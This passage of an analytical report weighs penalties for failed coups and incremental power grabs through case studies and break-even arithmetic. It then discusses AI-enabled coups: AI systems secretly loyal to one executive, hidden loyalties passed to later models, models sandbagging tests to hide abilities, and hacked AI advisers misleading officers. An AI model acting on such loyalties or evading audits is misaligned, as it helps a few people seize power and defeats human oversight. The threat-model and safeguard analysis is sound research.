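More recently, three former presidents received sentences for failed self-coups within about five months, which makes impunity look less dependable. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Jair Bolsonaro in September 2025, a Peruvian court convicted Pedro Castillo two months later, and Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026, after Da Ros and Gehrke had published. Appeals or pardons could still shorten these sentences, and three cases in countries with relatively independent courts don't establish a worldwide trend.

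All three convictions were for attempts at a sudden break with the constitution. Bolsonaro had earlier tried gradual measures, and he remained president when the courts and Congress blocked them. The recent prosecutions may therefore widen the gap in risk between the two strategies, by making sudden attempts riskier without doing much to punish incremental ones.

Leaders are harder to prosecute when each step they took was legal or arguably legal. Proposing an amendment that fails in parliament isn't normally a crime. But former leaders can still be convicted on other grounds. Convictions for corruption, political violence and human-rights abuses have become more common, according to Da Ros and Gehrke. Alberto Fujimori, who closed Peru's Congress in 1992, went to prison for political violence and corruption rather than for dismantling democracy.

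Several presidents who retreated from a bid to stay in power later faced this kind of prosecution:

- Zambia's parliament lifted Chiluba's immunity in 2002, soon after he left office. Prosecutors charged him with stealing public money, and a court acquitted him in 2009.
- Malawian prosecutors charged Muluzi with corruption in 2009 and dropped the case in 2023.
- A Colombian judge convicted Uribe of bribery and witness tampering in 2025, and an appeals court overturned the verdict less than three months later.
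- Ecuador's courts sentenced Rafael Correa to eight years for bribery in 2020. He was living in Belgium and has not served the sentence.

None of these charges concerned the attempt to change the term limit. The presidents might have faced them even if they had never tried to stay in office, and a successful attempt might only have postponed their trials. The prosecutions should therefore not be counted as a consequence of the failed step. They are relevant because a leader deciding whether to retreat has to consider that he may be prosecuted after he leaves office.

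Losing an election can bring similar risks to the people around a leader. Law and Justice lost power in Poland after the 2023 election. Two years later, parliament lifted the immunity of its former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, so that prosecutors could charge him over the alleged misuse of a fund for victims of crime. He denied wrongdoing. The government had lost almost nothing when it reversed course on the judges in 2018, but losing office exposed a leading minister to prosecution over a different matter.

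### Why retreat can become more costly

Each incremental step can protect a leader in office and make him more vulnerable once he leaves. Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, abolished his term limit in 2008 through amendments that also protected him from impeachment for almost anything he did. A leader who has taken over the courts and the prosecution service has little to fear from them. But the judges he dismisses and the opponents he jails may want him on trial later, and a successor can take over the same institutions.

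The risk of prosecution after leaving office can lead a president to attempt a self-coup with a lower chance of success. Suppose that his term-limit bid has failed, and he must choose between retiring on schedule and attempting a self-coup. Success is still worth 10 to him, and a failed self-coup is worth −20. If retirement is safe, it is worth 0, and he needs a 67% chance of success to justify the self-coup. If he has a 25% chance of being prosecuted after he retires, and prosecution is also worth −20, retirement is worth −5 and he needs only a 50% chance. If further abuses raise the chance of prosecution to 50%, retirement is worth −10 and he needs only 33%.

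A leader can therefore begin with steps that are easy to reverse and later end up in much the same position as an officer who expects a purge. The threat of prosecution deters someone who has not yet done anything illegal, but it can make greater risks seem worthwhile to someone who already expects prison. Zhu cites research by Andrea Cassani, which found that human-rights abuses and a desire for impunity were among the main reasons African leaders clung to office. This is consistent with the calculation, although leaders who commit abuses may also care more about power to begin with.

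A president can try to make retirement safer by choosing his successor, but that is unreliable too. Of the six attempts to govern through an ally, two succeeded and four failed, which shows how hard it is to control someone who now holds the office. Chiluba and Muluzi each chose his successor and then faced prosecution under him. Formal immunity may last longer, unless a later parliament removes it, as Zambia's did.

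Eight of the 12 presidents who met unexpected resistance kept going, perhaps because they feared prosecution. They may also have overestimated their support or wanted to stay in office. If fear of prosecution leads a president to respond to a setback with force, the risk of ejection can rise.

### A plausible range for the ejection risk

The range of 7% to 40% applies to failed constitutional amendments on term limits. The risk is probably lower for a failed bill or change to court rules, because such measures are less visible and easier to withdraw, but it is also harder to measure. The risk is far higher for self-coups, since nearly all the leaders who failed at them lost office.

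In the earlier ten-step example, the leader has a 74% chance of completing the series if the ejection risk is 7%, the low end of the range, but only a 21% chance if it is 40%, the high end. Both limits found in that example fall within this range. The limit is roughly 27% if ejection is about as bad for him as exile, and just under 10% if it is as bad as a failed coup.

But a leader doesn't usually face the highest risk at every step. Suppose nine of the ten steps are minor and carry a 5% risk of ejection after each failure, while the tenth is a term-limit bid that carries a 40% risk. The 5% is only an assumption, but with these risks he would have a 71% chance of completing the series. With a penalty of 5 for ejection, the series is worth about 5.6 on average, compared with about −5.6 for the coup plan in the earlier example, which has a 48% chance of success and a penalty of 20.

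These results favour incremental steps for an incumbent with a strong party, because he can survive most failures. They are much less encouraging for a president whose allies are already leaving him. Compaoré had successfully amended or reinterpreted his term limits before 2014, so he would have had reason to think he was safe.

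## Cases in which the penalty did not fit the strategy

Plotters whose coup fails usually face a heavier penalty than a president whose incremental step fails, but there are exceptions in both directions. Comparing some of these exceptions with a coup attempt that ended as expected helps show what determines the penalty.

### A coup attempt that ended as expected

Christian Malanga, a former captain in the Congolese army, lived in exile in the United States and considered himself president of a shadow government. On 19 May 2024 he led armed men who attacked a close ally of President Félix Tshisekedi and briefly occupied an office of the presidency in Kinshasa. He streamed the attack live on social media. Security forces killed him soon afterwards, and the army said he was resisting arrest.

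A military court then tried 51 people. It acquitted 14 and sentenced the other 37 to death in September, according to TRT World's *DRC hands down death sentences to six foreigners*. Earlier that year, the government had ended a moratorium on the death penalty that had lasted more than twenty years. Three of the condemned were Americans: Malanga's 21-year-old son Marcel, Marcel's friend Tyler Thompson, and a business associate, Benjamin Zalman-Polun. Thompson's family believed he had gone to Africa on holiday. Marcel's mother said her son was innocent and had simply followed his father.

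The Americans appealed and lost, but in April 2025 Tshisekedi commuted their sentences to life in prison. Kasongo, Rolley and Bujakera (2025), in *Congo commutes death sentences for US citizens in failed coup*, note that an American envoy was due to visit Congo that week. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Tshisekedi wanted to please Washington. His orders did not cover the other 34 people. Within days Congo handed the three Americans over to the United States, where prosecutors brought charges of their own.

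Malanga had little to protect him or his followers. The president he attacked stayed in power, no part of the army joined him, and few Congolese knew who he was. He was such an outsider that his attack may not meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt, which requires plotters from the military or the state elite.

### Chávez and Rawlings

Hugo Chávez and Jerry Rawlings also failed, but each later governed his country for more than a decade.

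On 4 February 1992, Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez and other officers tried to overthrow Venezuela's president, Carlos Andrés Pérez. Rebels captured several provincial targets, but Chávez's men failed to seize Pérez in Caracas, and Chávez surrendered the same day. The government let him speak on television to tell the remaining rebels to lay down their arms. He did so and took responsibility for the defeat. He had been little known, and the short broadcast made him famous.

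In May 1993, while Chávez was still in prison, the Senate suspended Pérez from office so that he could stand trial for misusing public money. The next elected president, Rafael Caldera, had expressed sympathy for the public's grievances on the day of the coup attempt, and he dropped the proceedings against Chávez in March 1994. Chávez left the army, built a political movement and won the presidency in December 1998 with 56% of the vote. De Bruin and Sullivan observe that purged officers usually lose the troops they would need to try again, but Chávez no longer needed troops because the failed coup had won him a following.

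Rawlings recovered much faster. On 15 May 1979 he led a small mutiny of airmen against Ghana's military government, which arrested him and put him on public trial. The trial publicized his complaints about corruption and poverty and made him popular with ordinary soldiers. On 4 June, before the trial ended, soldiers freed him and overthrew the government. The new ruling council, chaired by Rawlings, executed eight senior officers, including three former heads of state. It handed power to an elected president in September. Rawlings overthrew that president on 31 December 1981 and stayed in power until 2001.

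Shen-Bayh argues that a public trial deters plotters by making everyone else look loyal. Rawlings's trial seems to have done the opposite, because it let discontented soldiers see how many others sympathized with him. The government would probably have punished him severely if it had lasted, but it fell within three weeks of his arrest.

### Bukele's armed entry into the legislature

President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador wanted the Legislative Assembly to approve a $109 million loan for his security plan. In February 2020 his cabinet called an emergency session, but the Assembly refused to convene. On 9 February soldiers with rifles took over the building. *The Day the Commander-in-Chief Militarized Congress* (Peña and Barrera, 2020) describes how Bukele walked in among military cadets and sat in the chair of the Assembly's president. Only 31 of the 84 deputies were there. Bukele prayed and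 left without the loan, then told supporters outside that he would return with "the people" if the deputies did not act within a week.

El Faro's *Constitutional Court to Bukele Stop Using the Armed Forces* reports that the next day the court unanimously suspended the cabinet's summons and ordered Bukele not to use the army against the Assembly. It also told the defence minister and the police chief to stay out of politics. Bukele's office said it disagreed with the decision but would comply. Foreign governments, including the United States, condemned the use of soldiers.

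Bukele lost that confrontation, but neither the court nor the Assembly punished him for it. His party won a large majority in the 2021 election. In its first session, according to *Presidential reelection and unconstitutional mutations in El Salvador* (2025), the new Assembly removed all the judges of the constitutional chamber, who had restrained him in 2020, and appointed others. In September the new judges issued a ruling that El Faro described as intended to help Bukele's regime continue. He won re-election in 2024, and his party abolished presidential term limits the following year.

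Chin and Wright report for TPM that Bukele is the only leader in their data who kept his office after a failed self-coup, and that democracies usually remove such leaders. Their earlier figures allow at most nine failures. If there were nine, and only Bukele stayed in power, 89% of the leaders lost office. After failed term-limit amendments, between 7% and 40% did.

That 89% depends on uncertain classifications. Chin and Wright's December 2024 article named Joaquín Balaguer as the only survivor. Bukele had already completed his first term by then, so they must have changed either their list of failures or their test for keeping office. Bukele's act could also be described as an attempt to bully the legislature over a loan rather than a self-coup, which would make his retreat look like an ordinary walk-back. Both TPM and *How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice* count the attempt by Lucio Gutiérrez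 of Ecuador to control the courts as a failed self-coup, but it could also pass for an incremental step that went wrong. Moving a case like his from the self-coup list to the incremental list makes self-coups look safer and incrementalism more dangerous.

Leaders who lose office sometimes regain it. Chin and Wright, in Asia Times, count Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 American election as a self-coup attempt. Trump denied wrongdoing and left office on schedule. He never faced a criminal trial for those efforts, and he won the presidency again in 2024.

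### Compaoré's exile

Blaise Compaoré's attempt to extend his rule in Burkina Faso was an incremental step with a severe outcome. Protesters burned the parliament building on 30 October 2014, and he resigned the next day after the army deserted him.

France helped Blaise Compaoré escape, and he settled in neighbouring Ivory Coast, which gave him citizenship. In April 2022 a military court in Burkina Faso sentenced him in his absence to life in prison for complicity in the murder of his predecessor, Thomas Sankara, during the 1987 coup that brought Compaoré to power. The sentence did not concern term limits. A few months later he returned for talks with the country's then military ruler and left without being arrested.

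In September 2015 General Gilbert Diendéré, Compaoré's former military aide, led the presidential guard in a coup against Burkina Faso's transitional government. He gave up within about a week, and in 2019 a military court sentenced him to 20 years. Compaoré suffered more than presidents usually do after failed term-limit bids, but less than Diendéré, who went to prison. Much of the difference between the two men's fates comes from Compaoré's escape. If soldiers had stopped his convoy in 2014, he might have spent the following years in prison too.

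### Both strategies in Bolsonaro's career

Jair Bolsonaro tried gradual measures and then a coup plot within a single term as president of Brazil. Comparing his two strategies holds more constant than most comparisons do, because he faced the same constitution and many of the same judges throughout. *How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice* describes how Brazil's institutions blocked the gradual measures.

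| Gradual measure | What stopped it |
|---|---|
| Decrees reducing the role of civil society in policy councils | The Supreme Court suspended or limited them |
| Appointing a new Federal Police director during investigations into one of his sons | The Supreme Court blocked the appointment |
| A decree giving the federal government sole control of pandemic policy | The Supreme Court struck it down |
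| Changing the composition of the courts | Congress never agreed |
| Introducing printed ballots | Congress rejected the bill in 2021 |

None of these defeats removed him from office, but they did have consequences. The Supreme Court opened criminal investigations into attacks on its judges, and Bolsonaro came under investigation while he was still president. The court also forced the Senate to hold an inquiry into the government's handling of the pandemic, and his approval ratings plunged during the televised hearings. In June 2023, after he had left office, the electoral court barred him from running until 2030. It ruled that he had abused his power by calling foreign ambassadors to an official meeting and telling them, without evidence, that Brazil's voting machines were unreliable.

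The eight-year ban was a real penalty for a gradual attack on elections, but it left him free. His punishment for the coup plot was much harsher.

Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 49.1% to 50.9%. He then presented the commanders of the armed forces with a plan to declare a state of emergency, annul the result and hold a new election under a body staffed by senior officers. Conspirators also planned to kill Lula, his running mate and Justice Alexandre de Moraes. The head of the navy supported Bolsonaro, but the heads of the army and air force, whose support he most needed, refused. They did so even though, according to De Bruin and Sullivan, he had given government posts to almost 6,000 officers.

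Asking the two commanders for support also gave prosecutors witnesses against Bolsonaro, because both later testified that he had discussed the plan with them. An aide, Mauro Cid, made a plea bargain, and investigators found details of the plot on his phone and computer. The commanders had stayed out of the plot but, as Verfassungsblog's *Bolsonaro’s Conviction* (2025) points out, had not tried to stop Bolsonaro. Prosecutors did not charge them.

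On 11 September 2025, a Supreme Court panel sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison. It also convicted seven allies, including three retired generals and an admiral. Brazil had never punished anyone for a coup attempt. The court applied a law on crimes against democracy that Bolsonaro had signed in 2021.

Bolsonaro's earlier failures may have made the plot more attractive to him. He was already under investigation and would lose the protection of the presidency on 1 January 2023, so leaving peacefully probably had a negative value for him. That would lower his break-even probability, as in the earlier example of a president who fears prosecution after retirement. We don't know how likely he thought prosecution was.

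### Bolsonaro's legal position in late 2026

By late 2026 Bolsonaro was serving his sentence at home. Moraes allowed him to leave prison in March to recover from bronchopneumonia and extended the arrangement in July, according to *Decisão do STF pode reduzir prisão de Bolsonaro* (Neves, 2026).

Congress has also tried to shorten the sentence. It passed a bill on penalties for crimes against democracy in December 2025, Lula vetoed it, and legislators overrode the veto in April 2026. The law took effect in May, but Moraes suspended it almost immediately while the Supreme Court considered whether it was constitutional. The court began to judge the case on 4 December (Gullino, *STF começa a julgar validade da Lei da Dosimetria*, 2026). Voting was due to close on 15 December, and Diario de Pernambuco expected the judges to uphold the law (*STF deve validar Lei da Dosimetria, que pode reduzir pena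 de Bolsonaro*, 2026).

Courts could previously add the penalty for attempting a coup to the penalty for trying to abolish the democratic order by force. Under the new law, when both crimes occur in the same context, the judge applies only the coup penalty, increased by between a sixth and a half. Prisoners can also move to a lighter regime sooner. A separate sentence reduction for crimes committed in a crowd excludes leaders, so Bolsonaro probably won't receive it.

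Tarde's *Lei da Dosimetria* reports that his allies estimate his sentence would fall to 22 years and one month, and his time in closed prison from five years and 11 months to three years and three months. Neves gives a lower estimate for the time in closed prison, about two years and four months. A judge would have to recalculate his sentence individually before any reduction took effect.

Bolsonaro's original 27-year sentence is therefore a misleading guide to the punishment for a failed plot, because three years and three months is 12% of it. The remaining years would still restrict him, though, and according to TPM, his conviction makes him ineligible for the presidency even with a pardon.

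The 2026 election gave Bolsonaro a chance of earlier release, because his son Flávio promised to free him as his first act as president. Excélsior's *Corte Suprema de Brasil evaluará en diciembre ley que reduce pena* reports that Flávio led in the first round but lost the run-off to Lula. However, the Bolsonaros' party will be the largest in both chambers of Congress from February 2027, so it will be better placed to seek a wider amnesty.

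### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases the penalty depended on who held power afterwards. Rawlings and Chávez escaped long imprisonment because the governments that arrested them did not last. Bukele kept control of the government, while Malanga's followers had to hope for mercy from the president they had attacked.

Keeping power after a failure depends heavily on the army. Chin and Wright say in Asia Times that when self-coups fail, it is usually because military and party leaders defect. Bukele's soldiers, by contrast, obeyed him, and he withdrew them himself, so he still had their support the next day. Compaoré and Bolsonaro could not rely on their senior officers, and both soon lost the protection of office.

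Independent courts make gradual measures more likely to fail, but they usually leave the president in place, as Brazil's Supreme Court did for four years. The same judges are much more likely to imprison a leader who has attempted a coup. Their independence also gives defendants some protection. Bolsonaro received a public trial and a prison term, while a military court in Congo sentenced 37 people to death. Courts have little effect on a leader who can replace the judges. El Salvador's constitutional judges could order Bukele to stop, but his party removed them once it controlled the legislature.

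Public support may help a plotter more after he has been punished than before. A popular plotter can hope for an early release or a political comeback. Chávez and Rawlings won sympathy that Malanga never had, and Bolsonaro's supporters elected legislators who voted to shorten his sentence. But support did not prevent Bolsonaro's conviction, and Verfassungsblog cites polls from 2025 in which 54% of Brazilians opposed an amnesty.

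Clemency often depends on changes the plotter can't control. Caldera released Chávez after a change of government, and Azerbaijan pardoned Surat Huseynov in 2004, five years after convicting him of a coup attempt. Foreign governments can also affect the outcome. The American envoy's visit may have helped the prisoners in Congo, where one man made the decision. The United States imposed 50% tariffs on Brazil and sanctioned Moraes before the trial, but the court still convicted Bolsonaro.

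### Why the cases can't give frequencies

Apart from Malanga, these people are well known partly because something unusual happened to them, and Bukele is included because he is an exception in Chin and Wright's data. Chávez and Rawlings both ruled their countries later, but their cases don't show how likely a typical plotter is to do so. Nobody has published a reliable count of failed plotters who later took power. If the leaders of ten of Powell and Thyne's 230 failed attempts had done so, that would be only about 4%.

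Compaoré's case has the same problem in reverse, since failed incremental steps that end quietly seldom become well known.

The cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. Chávez had public sympathy, a discredited opponent and a new president willing to release him. Any one of these might have been enough, or he might have needed all three.

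## How advanced AI could change the odds and the penalties

Plotters and rulers have always needed other people to act for them, as Bolsonaro and Compaoré found when their officers withheld support. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could end this dependence, so that a small group or even one person could seize a country, including an established democracy.

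Their argument is about AI that can outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they judged such AI to be far beyond existing systems but likely enough to prepare for. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of it, if each copy used no more computation than a human brain. They make no claim about how many people would want to use it to take power.

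Military AI systems wouldn't have to replace a whole army for a coup to succeed. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana that returned Rawlings to power, and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. Forces this small can win if no other armed group intervenes. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says 10% of a country's military AI systems could be enough if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

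### AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader

A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. Davidson and colleagues describe a government that rushes to buy such robots because a rival power is arming. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots would then carry out an illegal order. The same could happen in the civil service if a president replaced officials with AI systems that prioritized his instructions.

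Advanced AI would mainly change a coup's chance of success, because soldiers and officials could no longer stop it by refusing to take part. It would also weaken the coordination problem in the models of Apolte and of Boix and Svolik, because a robot that obeys one person doesn't need to predict what others will do.

Detection risk would matter much less, since the leader would be acting openly. Davidson told AXRP that a president who defends each move as legitimate has "less downside risk" than a company that builds in hidden loyalties. Davidson uses "executive coup" for both a self-coup and the gradual removal of checks, and this remark fits the gradual kind best. If a court or legislature rejected the plan for loyal robots, that would be a failed incremental step, and the president could probably back down. If he sent the robots to close the legislature and they failed, that would be a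 failed self-coup, and almost every leader who has failed at one has lost office.

Davidson thinks an army of robots answering only to the president would violate the spirit of the American Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out. This uncertainty helps a would-be autocrat, because building such an army would be arguably legal.

### AI systems with secret loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve the army or ministry that used it while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. The executive could tell the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. If defence contractors later used those models to design military systems, those systems could have the same loyalty.

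AI models with hidden loyalties to a plotter would raise his chance of success by giving him forces inside the institutions that are supposed to stop him. They could raise or lower his risk of detection, because no human accomplice would have to know about the plan, but the models themselves would be evidence. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing attempts to train deceptive models were basic and easy to discover. They expect hidden loyalties to become more sophisticated, especially where outside auditors have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, though detection methods will improve too.

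A secret loyalty also has to stay hidden for a long time. Davidson told AXRP that someone might invent a new test years later, run it on a stored copy of an old model and expose the scheme. If the chance of discovery is 5% a year, a plotter who has to wait five years for the army to have enough of his machines faces a 23% risk of detection. Waiting ten years raises the risk to 40%, the same as for the conspirator with ten human recruits in the earlier example.

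The penalty for being caught early could be light. Davidson and colleagues point out that inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system may not be illegal at present, and they want explicit rules against it. An executive whose scheme came to light before any attempt might therefore lose his job and reputation but keep his freedom. Suppose a plot has a 23% chance of being discovered beforehand and, if it stays secret, a 90% chance of working. Success is worth 10 and a failed attempt is worth −20. If early discovery is also worth −20, the plot is worth about 0.8 on average. If early discovery is worth only −5, the average rises to about 4.2.

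A failed attempt to make an AI system secretly loyal to the plotter might also go unnoticed, so the plotter could try again. In that respect, preparing an AI-enabled coup could resemble incremental power-seeking more than a conventional conspiracy, which one nervous recruit can end.

### Exclusive access to powerful AI

A few people might also control much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise, and a government might merge them for security reasons. The gap between projects could widen quickly once AI can do AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, within four months of full automation of that research, better software alone would produce as much progress as the previous three years did. Executives at a leading project could then use AI to replace the researchers who now share access to the best models.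 Davidson and colleagues also list reasons to expect more competition, including cheaper ways to catch up and the theft of models, but consider these weaker.

Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to plan a coup, break into military systems or develop new weapons, all of which would raise the chance of success. The risk of detection would also fall, because there would be no human engineers to report the project, and a secretly loyal model could hide its abilities by doing badly on tests.

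Better AI could even help with an old-fashioned military coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which nearly all officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup already has broad support. Plotters have traditionally used captured radio stations in the same way, to persuade the rest of the army that resistance is hopeless.

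Exclusive access to advanced AI seems less dangerous on its own than when combined with loyal AI systems. Davidson told AXRP it was unclear whether someone could carry out a coup with superior AI advice alone. He thought the obvious use of that advice would be to get loyal systems into the army and government, by political manoeuvring or by hiding their loyalty.

The table below shows how the three mechanisms affect the terms of the break-even calculation. The effects on success and detection follow closely from what Davidson and colleagues argue. The effects on the penalty are inferences, since they address whether a coup would work rather than how a state would punish a failed one.

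| | Chance of success | Detection risk | Penalty for failure | Value of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Higher, because nobody refuses | Matters less, because he acts openly | Low for a rejected proposal, high for a failed self-coup | Higher, because he depends on fewer supporters |
| Secret loyalty | Higher, if the loyalty works as intended | Lower at first, but grows with time | Possibly low before an attempt, high after one | Higher, if the loyalty lasts after the coup |
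| Exclusive access | Higher, through better plans and weapons | Lower, because fewer people know | Little direct effect | Higher, because rivals can't catch up |

### What Davidson and colleagues say about failure

Davidson and colleagues point out that people may not know in advance how a military AI system would respond to an order to join a coup, particularly if its developers never trained it for that situation. They note that anyone who could reliably predict the response would find a coup "much less risky" to attempt. A president with exclusive access to AI advisers could ask them which systems would obey him, while a plotter who relies on human support has to ask his fellow officers, any of whom might inform on him.

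They also expect people to avoid the riskier methods. They think a company is more likely to sabotage its competitors by hacking them if the government approves or the attack is untraceable. In their view, an executive who secretly built an army would be taking a bigger risk than one who built ordinary factories and robots and converted them to military use only when someone challenged him.

They hope to prevent seizures of power partly through deterrence. They suggest that many powerful people are opportunists who would consider seizing power only if they had an easy chance. Safeguards that removed the easy chances might then stop most attempts, even if a determined plotter could get around them. In this report's terms, safeguards would keep opportunists' chance of success below their break-even probability.

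These remarks all concern the chance of failing or being caught, not the severity of the punishment. Davidson and colleagues therefore give reasons to think the better odds AI offers could outweigh the penalty, but not that AI would reduce it.

### How AI could outweigh the penalty

AI could improve a plot's odds by reducing the number of people who have to know about it. In the earlier example, where each recruit had a 5% chance of revealing the plot, ten recruits brought a detection risk of 40%. If AI did the work of eight of them, the remaining two would bring a risk of only about 10%. Suppose AI also raised the chance of success on the day from 80% to 90%, because no units would refuse orders or change sides. The overall chance of success would then rise from 48% to 81%. If a plotter would gain 10 from success and lose 20 from failure, compared with not trying, he needs a 67% chance of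 success to make the attempt worthwhile. AI would lift the plan above that threshold even if the punishment stayed the same.

Success might also be worth more. A ruler with an automated army and civil service would have less reason to fear a second coup, a general strike or a prosecutor. Davidson and colleagues think such a ruler could hold power indefinitely, with AI systems continuing to pursue his goals. If this doubled the value of success from 10 to 20, the break-even probability would fall from 67% to 50%.

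The prospect of permanent rule makes the risk of punishment easier to accept, but it doesn't reduce the punishment for a failed coup. If a plotter's robots malfunctioned on the first morning, the government would still be able to put him on trial.

Permanent rule would also be worse for the leader's accomplices. Davidson and colleagues warn that a new ruler could replace even his closest allies with loyal machines. Goldring and Matthews found that key military plotters faced a 17% risk of being purged. If AI raised that risk to 50%, and a purge wiped out everything such a plotter had gained, success would be worth 5 to him instead of 10, and he would need an 80% chance of success before joining. Accomplices therefore have reason to be more wary than the leader, and a leader who still needed a few of them might find them harder to recruit.

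### Defenders with AI of their own

If AI helps plotters, it could also help the people trying to stop them. Auditors could use AI to search a model for hidden loyalties, and governments could use it to find weaknesses in military software before anyone exploits them. Davidson and colleagues recommend both. They also want AI companies to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, and armies to buy from more than one supplier, so that a single compromised model can't control most of the weapons.

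These measures work best against secret loyalties and hacking, where the contest is partly technical. They offer less protection against a president who gives the orders openly. When asked on AXRP why other people wouldn't use their own AI against such a president, Davidson replied that they couldn't install it on robots the government controlled. Their AI could analyse the president's actions and advise on how to resist, but it would have no legal authority and no weapons.

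Competition between companies has a similar limit. If several companies had equally good AI systems, no one executive would have exclusive access. But a head of state might still be able to buy from all of the companies and demand loyalty from each system.

### Plans that nobody has tried

A coup planned by AI would be the first of its kind, and nobody could rehearse all of it without exposing the plot. Even simple plans have failed through oversights, such as the telephone line that the Spanish plotters forgot to cut in 1981. An AI planner would probably catch an oversight like that, but its plan would depend on new machines and on predictions about how millions of people would react to them.

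Davidson thinks strategic planning may be one of the later skills AI masters. He told AXRP that models have plenty of conversations to learn persuasion from, and by June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues had reported that AI systems could out-persuade debate champions. Politics offers far less usable feedback. A model can be trained on records of thousands of historical decisions, but it is hard to determine from them which decisions caused the results.

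The machines could also fail to work together. An automated army would consist of hundreds of AI systems controlling different equipment, often designed by different contractors. Davidson doesn't know whether an AI company could keep secret control of them all, and says it "might be really hard". Engineers at the contractors might notice flaws, and armies already look for hidden weaknesses because they worry about foreign spies.

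This uncertainty is particularly discouraging for someone who faces a severe penalty. Suppose a plotter puts his chance of success at 81%, but there is a 25% chance that his plan rests on a mistake that guarantees failure. His real chance is then about 61%, which is too low even if his only alternative is to do nothing. An AI adviser could help by giving honest estimates, but a plotter has few ways to check them.

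### Refusals, reports and records

An AI system could refuse to help plotters. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models to follow the law and to refuse requests to assist a coup or insert secret loyalties. If such training worked, plotters who replaced soldiers with machines would no longer face refusals from the soldiers but could face them from the machines.

Replacing human recruits with AI would also change a plotter's risk of being reported. Copies of the same model tend to behave more alike than human recruits do, so a plotter who persuaded one copy might have persuaded them all. But if the model had been built to report him, he would have no loyal copies to fall back on. His risk would depend less on the size of his workforce and more on whether he had correctly judged how the model was trained.

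A model that refuses to help with a coup might still help with parts of one, because much of the work looks like lobbying, legal research or ordinary cybersecurity when split into separate requests. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep logs of how people use their models and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions. Senior executives are the hardest people to restrain because they might demand a version of the model without safeguards, so the security rules would have to apply to them too.

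Records of how an AI model was trained could threaten plotters more than the model's refusals to help them. Davidson and colleagues propose giving auditors access to a model's training data, the code used to create the model and the history of changes to that code. They cite an experiment in which teams who could search the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. A plotter might delete the evidence to escape an audit, but the missing records would look suspicious.

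Good records might also make punishment more accurate. An AI company's logs could record who gave each instruction and when. If this made innocent people less likely to be accused, staying loyal would be safer, which would strengthen deterrence. But this assumes that an independent court examines the logs. A ruler who controlled the AI company could forge them.

The AI may also not be loyal to the plotter. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that an executive who created a secretly loyal model should worry that it had secret goals of its own. Filan imagined a one-in-twenty chance of this and pointed out that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life to lose. If the plotter loses 20 in those cases after an apparent victory, success is worth 8.5 on average instead of 10, and the break-even probability rises from 67% to about 70%.

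Davidson was not convinced that this would stop anyone, because a company that had tested its model and decided to release it would already have accepted some risk of hidden goals, and training the model to be loyal to the chief executive needn't increase that risk much. Filan answered that a coup would require the company to put its AI in charge of far more than it otherwise would, particularly in the army. Davidson agreed that this was a good point but expected companies to deploy their systems widely anyway. They therefore disagree about how cautious AI companies would be if they weren't planning a coup.

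### How a frightened state might punish a failed AI coup

A government that had narrowly survived an AI-enabled coup might punish the plotters more severely than it would after an ordinary coup, because it had come close to losing power permanently. This is a guess, since no AI-enabled coup has taken place. In the example with an 81% chance of success, the penalty would have to rise from 20 to about 43 before the plotter would do better not to try. Doubling it to 40 would not quite be enough, because he would then need an 80% chance of success to break even.

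Advanced AI could also reduce the penalties for failure. A government might depend so heavily on an AI company that it hesitated to imprison its leaders, or it might accept a quiet resignation to avoid admitting that its weapons had been compromised. Rawlings and Chávez needed a change of government to escape punishment, but an executive whose systems ran the army's supply lines might be able to bargain with a government that survived the attempt.

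### The coup against the slow route

The comparison so far has been between attempting a coup and doing nothing. A head of government can usually also gather power in steps. This slower route was worth about 5 on average in the earlier examples where ejection from office was about as bad as exile. AI could make it worth more. Suppose the route takes ten steps, and AI raises the chance of success on each attempt from 70% to 80% and lowers the risk of ejection after a failed attempt from 10% to 6%. The chance of completing all ten steps would rise from 66% to 86%, and the route would be worth nearly 8.

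These improvements are plausible if Davidson and colleagues are right to expect that AI will help a leader win elections, find legal loopholes and remove checks while keeping plausible deniability. Governments also have many legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's taxes and permits examined without changing any law.

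The table compares a coup with each alternative, keeping the value of success at 10 and the penalty for failure at 20. All these values are illustrative.

| Best alternative to a coup | Value of the alternative | Success needed to justify a coup | Is 81% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 67% | Yes |
| The slow route without AI | 5 | 83% | No |
| The slow route with AI | 8 | 93% | No |

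With an 81% chance of success, the AI-enabled coup is worth 4.3 on average, which is better than nothing but slightly worse than the slow route was before AI. The slow route's advantage grows when AI helps both strategies. Even a plan with only a 5% risk of detection and a 98% chance of success once launched would fall just short of the 93% needed. A leader with a good slow route therefore has little reason to attempt a coup, however much AI improves his odds.

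The result assumes the prize is the same in both cases. If a coup led to complete control worth 15, while the slow route with AI remained worth 8, the coup would need only an 80% chance of success, so 81% would be enough. But a leader who gathered power gradually might end up with the same loyal machines and control, which would make the slow route more valuable too.

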